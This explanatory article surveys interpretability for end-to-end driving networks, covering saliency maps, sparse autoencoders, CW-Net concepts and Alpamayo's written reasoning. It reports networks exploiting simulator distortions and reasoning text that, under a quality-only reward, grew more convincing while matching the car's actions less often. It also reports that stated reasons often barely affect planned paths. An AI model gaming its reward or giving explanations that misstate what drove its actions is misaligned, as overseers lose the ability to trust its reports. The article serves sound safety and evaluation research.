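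Sharpness is also a poor guide to how well a map shows what the network uses. Nvidia's group counted nearly pixel-level detail among the advantages of its method. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared two methods on 200 images by deleting pixels in the order of importance each method gave them and measuring how fast the network's confidence fell. Lower scores mean a faster fall. Random deletion scored 0.211, the sharper method (Grad-CAM++) 0.110 and the blurrier one (Grad-CAM) 0.081. The sharper maps outlined the fingers but left out surrounding areas that the network also used. The task was very different from driving, but the study included the random comparison that the 2017 pixel-shift test lacked.

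Other steering researchers have built such a check into the method itself. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, a 2017 paper by Kim and Canny summarised in *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), describes a steering network that produces its own map of image regions. Some of these regions were spurious, so a second step tested which ones influenced the output and removed the rest.

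Saliency maps can be useful even when they explain little. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a copy of PilotNet on 54,000 images, then trained a second network to predict the first one's errors from its VisualBackProp maps. They counted a steering-wheel error of more than five degrees as unsafe. When the wheel was within 30 degrees of straight, the second network caught 42% of unsafe errors using the maps and 18% using the camera images. Between 60 and 90 degrees, it caught 68% with either input. The maps evidently contain information about when the network will fail, but the study doesn't report how many false alarms the second network raised.

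Each map still covers only one image. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls this the main disadvantage of such methods, because engineers can't directly generalise from single cases. Another limit is that a saliency map shows, at best, where in the image the network gets its information, not what it computes from that information. In 2019, Nvidia's group first noticed from the way its networks drove, not from saliency maps, that they were exploiting distortions in the simulator. A map that marked a lamppost would not have shown whether the network was using the post's position or its unnatural lean.

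### Sparse autoencoders

Newer research tries to identify what a network's internal values represent. This is difficult because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a list of "features" and rebuilds the first network's internal values by combining only a few of them at a time. Because of this limit, each feature tends to stand for one recognisable thing.

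A group at Purdue University applied this to a driving network with one front camera. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained the driving network on 250,000 examples from Waymo, the self-driving car company. Besides the camera image, it receives the car's motion over the past four seconds and the route intent: straight, left or right. It generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds and selects the one with the lowest predicted error. Just before this step, the network holds its summary of the situation in 384 numbers, x. The autoencoder converts them into 384 features, z, and back:

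z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc · x, 24)), x̂ = W_dec · z

TopK keeps the 24 largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec to bring the rebuilt numbers x̂ as close as possible to x, after some rescaling.

To find out which features depended on the scene, the researchers used AI tools to edit 615 camera images and left the motion and route inputs unchanged. The edits included turning green traffic lights red (193 images), adding pedestrians (145) and adding stop signs (46). In one example, turning a light red strongly altered a small set of features and changed the selected path from driving on to stopping. But in another image the editing program warped the scene and deleted parked cars, and in a third a clearly visible new stop sign shortened the path only slightly.

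They then intervened on the features, which Nvidia's saliency maps did not allow. They increased one feature at a time, rebuilt the 384 numbers and had the network compute a path again. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, increasing it artificially should make the car brake. The effect went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edits and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Some individual features were much more reliable. One increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to the scene don't have a clear effect on braking.

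In the study, features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The researchers could recover the route intent from these groups alone with 98.3% accuracy. However, the network received the route intent and the car's recent motion as inputs, so the result shows that it keeps this information in an orderly form but doesn't show that it worked out the intended turn from the road.

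A further analysis measured how much each input contributed to the network's features. The researchers ran 9,000 images through the network with every combination of three route intents and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. Route intent and motion, separately and together, accounted for the remaining two thirds. These shares depend partly on the two motion histories chosen, a stopped car and one moving steadily at about six metres per second.

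All these tests used recorded scenes, so the network's steering output did not affect later images and its errors could not build up.

### Using features to find and fix faults

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) went further in *Driving the Wrong Way* and used features to change how a network drives. They added sparse autoencoders to two larger driving networks that score many possible paths. One of the networks calculates separate scores for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other aspects of driving. Features that were active when there was a car ahead affected all of these scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. The network had probably learned a correlation instead of the actual cause, since a car close in front often means a junction or a red light.

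Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features that seemed harmful, which raised the overall driving score on a benchmark of recorded scenes from 0.496 to 0.593. Part of this gain offset the loss from adding the autoencoder, since the original network had scored 0.524 without it. The altered network kept to the drivable area more often (0.875, up from 0.746) but made less progress along its route (0.538, down from 0.638). Whether this more cautious driving is an improvement depends on how the benchmark weights each measure.

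Another approach is to train the network to be easier to interpret. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) added a term to the training loss that encourages the feature maps to respond to different parts of the image. They report that the network committed fewer traffic infractions in the CARLA simulator. Its maps are more distinct, but they still show only which regions contributed to a command.

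## Whether to trust a driving network that cannot be explained

In *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, published in MIT Technology Review in April 2017, Knight (2017) used Nvidia's car as the leading example of AI that its makers couldn't explain. Knight wrote that the car "didn't follow a single instruction provided by an engineer or programmer" (quoted in Slashdot's *A Big Problem With AI*), and argued that deep learning, the technique behind the car, shouldn't spread to uses such as medical diagnosis unless its creators could understand it better.

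The network controlled only the steering, while ordinary cruise control set the car's speed. Nvidia's engineers chose the recordings used for training and calculated the corrected steering for every altered image. But they wrote no rule for how to steer, and nobody can read one from the trained network's 250,000 parameters.

Without such a rule, engineers can't list in advance the situations in which the car will fail. After a crash they can replay the images and reproduce the wrong command, but no single faulty step will stand out, so they can't be sure that retraining has removed the cause. When simulator and road results diverged in 2019, Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia needed "much thought" to work out that the networks were exploiting distorted images.

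### Mobileye's argument about data

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a mathematical case against end-to-end training in April 2016, the same month as the DAVE-2 paper. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) compares end-to-end training with modular driving by how many examples engineers need to show that a system is safe enough.

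Suppose a system may fail in at most a fraction ε of situations. A tester has to see some failures to distinguish it from a system that fails twice as often. At a failure rate of 2ε, the first failure appears after about 1/(2ε) examples on average, which is 500 million examples if ε is one in a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expected training to need several orders of magnitude more examples than testing.

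A modular system offers a way around this. For the car to hit another vehicle, two things must happen together: the detector misses a vehicle (z₁), and that vehicle is in a dangerous position (z₂). The probability of both is

P(z₁ and z₂) = P(z₂) · P(z₁ | z₂)

The argument then assumes that the detector is no more likely to miss a dangerous vehicle than any other. This is plausible, because dangerous vehicles are close and easy to see, and strange-looking ones are more often at the roadside than directly ahead. The probability of failure is then at most P(z₂) · P(z₁), and engineers can measure the two parts separately. A radar that detects vehicles independently of the camera adds a third factor. For T events that must all occur before the car fails, the general form is

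P(failure) ≤ cᵀ · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

where c allows for a limited amount of dependence between the events. With c = 1.1 and three events that each have a probability of one in a million, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, about 23 million examples in which none of the three events occurs would establish this with 99% confidence. An end-to-end system would need around 10¹⁸ examples.

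Most of this saving in data depends on c being small. If one drive in a million takes place in snow heavy enough to cover both the camera and the radar, the two will fail together about once in a million drives, however reliable each is otherwise. To measure c directly, engineers must observe such joint failures, which requires the data that the argument was meant to save.

The bound for the whole car also includes the chance that it fails even though every module has worked. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this chance is close to zero, and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. But it also includes failures caused by information that no module was designed to pass on, which were Nvidia's main objection to modular driving.

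The part of the argument about testing end-to-end systems doesn't depend on either assumption. The difficulty of testing mattered little for PilotNet, which failed about once every 500 kilometres on highways. But engineers would have to drive a system a thousand times better for about 500,000 kilometres to see each failure. They would also have to repeat much of that distance after every update, because retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere.

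### Nvidia's answer

In the 2020 history, Bojarski and colleagues accepted that people usually can't fully understand how a large network produces its output. They attributed this to the complexity of the task and concluded that "high performance inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability". For example, they doubted that anyone could write adequate rules for a snow-covered road like the one PilotNet drove on in New Jersey in 2018. For safety, they wanted to add redundancy by combining the network with different kinds of systems.

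Their evidence supports learned systems over hand-written rules, which for decades had limited success at recognising objects in images. It doesn't show that a learned system has to be completely opaque to perform well.

The group's experience also shows why engineers want at least partial explanations. Bojarski and colleagues warn that bugs in neural networks tend to be easy to miss, because a network with a mistake in its design or training often still works, only less well. For example, PilotNet's predicted path sometimes jittered from one frame to the next, but the car smoothed out the movement and still drove reasonably well. The engineers eventually traced the jitter to wrong labels in the training data. To find such faults, they used saliency maps and plots of how the error changed as they added data.

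Human brains are opaque too, as defenders of opaque systems often point out, but a driving examiner can rely on a great deal of knowledge about people. Drivers can't say how they recognise the edge of a lane, and the examiner doesn't ask them to, but someone who stops for one cyclist will almost certainly stop for another in a different jacket. Nobody can assume this of a network, especially after Nvidia's networks learned to steer by image distortions too small for people to see. Unlike a driver's faults, a network's faults are also present in every car with the same software.

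### What explanation costs and whether it helps

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional tested the supposed trade-off with CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), published in Nature on 2 September 2026. Their starting point was a planner, a neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how they inserted CW-Net into the middle of it:

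1. CW-Net converts the planner's internal values into concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". It learned these from 130 million scenes with labels.
2. The last part of the planner has to use the concepts to choose a path.
3. A display shows the concepts to the person in the car as it drives.

The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that the car would drive as before. Tomov, a Motional engineer and co-author of the paper, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that its driving ability differs from that of leading algorithms by less than 1%. He adds that the planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". The loss in driving ability might be larger with a stronger planner.

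In one test the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that it was stopping for the cone. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, which showed that the driver was wrong. CW-Net's display suggested that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, although there wasn't one. It couldn't show why an empty stretch of road had activated the concept of a stopped vehicle.

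The second case matters more for safety. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but a separate emergency braking system was stopping it, because the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The safety driver believed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account until CW-Net showed that it wasn't, and was more careful around the cyclist afterwards. Watching only the car's behaviour would not have revealed the fault, however many times the car stopped.

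These are individual cases, but in larger online studies using situations recorded on Las Vegas roads, CW-Net's explanations also helped non-experts predict what the car would do.

Tomov expects that such tools could become a requirement as regulators ask for more transparency. Motional has an interest in that outcome, and Tomov doesn't cite a rule that requires them.

Nvidia now also has models that produce explanations. Its Alpamayo models take in camera images and the car's recent motion, generate a short text that gives a driving decision and its causes, and then generate a path. For *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia trained an early version on 700,000 video segments with such texts and compared it with a model trained to output only paths. Each model proposed six paths covering about six seconds, and Nvidia measured the average distance between the best one and the path the car really took.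 The text reduced this error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres in difficult scenes and from 0.834 to 0.794 metres in ordinary scenes.

Nvidia also ran the models through 75 difficult scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator in which errors can build up. With the text, the car left the road in 11% of the scenes, compared with 17% without it. But the average distance between incidents was almost the same with the text (0.87 kilometres) as without it (0.86 kilometres) when Nvidia excluded close encounters from behind, for which it didn't hold the car responsible.

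Generating the text takes time and computing power. Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds per decision in road tests, about three times the interval between DAVE-2's steering commands. A car at highway speed travels about three metres in 99 milliseconds. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) shows that in November 2026 the company was still working on fitting such models into a car's computer.

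Good simulator results don't require a model of this kind either. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only network that scored higher in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. The network has 68 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 billion in Alpamayo 1.5.

These results count against a strict reading of Nvidia's 2020 position, because some explanation came with little or no loss of driving ability. But Bojarski and colleagues were writing about fine-grained explainability, and a few concepts or a sentence of text does not account for everything a network computes.

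### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation can sound right yet be unrelated to how the network chose its path. CW-Net's design gives some protection against this. According to Tomov, the final stage acts only on the concepts, so a concept on the display is part of the calculation that produced the path. The label may still poorly describe what activated the concept, as it did in the cone case. A concept's numerical score could also carry information that its name doesn't convey.

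Alpamayo has no such restriction. A separate network, the decoder, starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the decoder can draw on everything the main model has stored, including the images, the car's past motion and the text. The decoder can therefore produce a path from the images without using the text.

Nvidia knew that the text and the path could disagree. For *Alpamayo-R1*, its researchers wrote a program that converts a path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and checks whether these match the decision in the text. In a small version of the model, they matched in 62% of cases. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives scores for its outputs. When they rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another AI model, the grade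 rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of matches fell to 53%. The explanations had become more convincing but described the car's behaviour less accurately. Adding a reward for agreement raised the share of matches to 85%.

Agreement still doesn't show that the text influenced the path, since the model could derive both from the images separately. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by editing the text and having the model compute the path again. They deleted the text in some runs and changed its decision in others, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because any change of wording can move the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a rewording with the same meaning. They also blanked out the cameras, to give a sense of scale for the text's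 effect.

The table gives their results on Nvidia's recorded scenes for two Alpamayo models and AutoVLA, a driving model from another group. The last three columns show how far the path moved, averaged along its length.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Text deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
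| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but changing the decision in the text moved the path less than deleting the text did. The text described the path well but didn't have much control over it. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could explain some of the match between the text and the path.

Alpamayo-1.5 showed almost the reverse pattern. Changing the decision in the text moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a highway lane, so the text clearly can influence the car. But deleting the text changed the path barely more than rewording it did, and the stated direction predicted the path no better than chance.

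The direction test is crude because it uses only the path's endpoint. A car that nudges left around a barrier may be back in the middle of its lane a few seconds later, and a bend in the road can take it to the right. This limitation may explain part of the gap between these results and Nvidia's 85%, which came from a different measure and a smaller model. But Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of only one centimetre apart, so a passenger who read "nudge left" would have learned almost nothing about where the car would end up.

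Manalu and colleagues also used an image editor to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. The new texts no longer mentioned the object, which is evidence that they depended on the images. But the path didn't always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same.

Other studies also found a weak link between a driving model's written reasoning and the path it plans. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning made little difference, while removing information about the car's motion and route made planning much worse. This is compatible with Nvidia's finding that the texts improved driving, because learning to write them may improve a network's internal processing during training, even if the text later has little effect on the path.

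In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory texts and saw no change in its path, though they tried this in only one scene. They also asked 13 models questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Across the models, accuracy on these questions barely correlated with accuracy in predicting paths (r = −0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% correctly, less than the 46% expected from guessing, although they counted unreadable answers as wrong.

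Nvidia has since released a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which these tests didn't cover. A Chinese news item, 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, reports that the model became available for commercial use in August 2026. Nvidia presents the model's written reasoning as a way for developers to verify driving decisions. The results for the earlier models are a reason to test that claim before relying on it.

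### A second system as a guard

Nvidia now pairs an end-to-end driving system with a conventional safety system, an approach that resembles the redundancy the PilotNet group called for in 2020. Such a safety system can check whether the network's path leaves the road or comes too close to an obstacle, even if no one can explain why the network chose that path. Checking a path this way is simpler than finding a good one. If engineers wrote the checks, they can also say exactly why the safety system intervened.

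The potential gain comes from multiplying failure rates, as in Mobileye's argument. If a network makes a dangerous error every 500 kilometres and the guard misses one in a thousand of them, a dangerous error gets through every 500,000 kilometres. This again assumes that the two don't tend to fail together. If both rely on the same camera, low sun could blind them at once. A conventional guard also has the weaknesses of modular driving, so it might mistake a seam in a patched road for a lane boundary and reject a good path.

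The guard doesn't explain the network's decisions, and it can catch only the errors its checks cover. A car that brakes for a vehicle that isn't there, as Motional's did near the cone, stays on the road and hits nothing in front of it. A guard that checks only for collisions ahead would let it brake, even with a truck close behind.

A guard can also hide the faults it corrects. In Motional's cyclist test, the emergency brake worked so reliably that the planner seemed to be working too. Engineers could detect such faults without explaining the network by recording every intervention and counting it as a planner failure. They would then know that the planner had failed to allow for the cyclist, but would still have to find out why.
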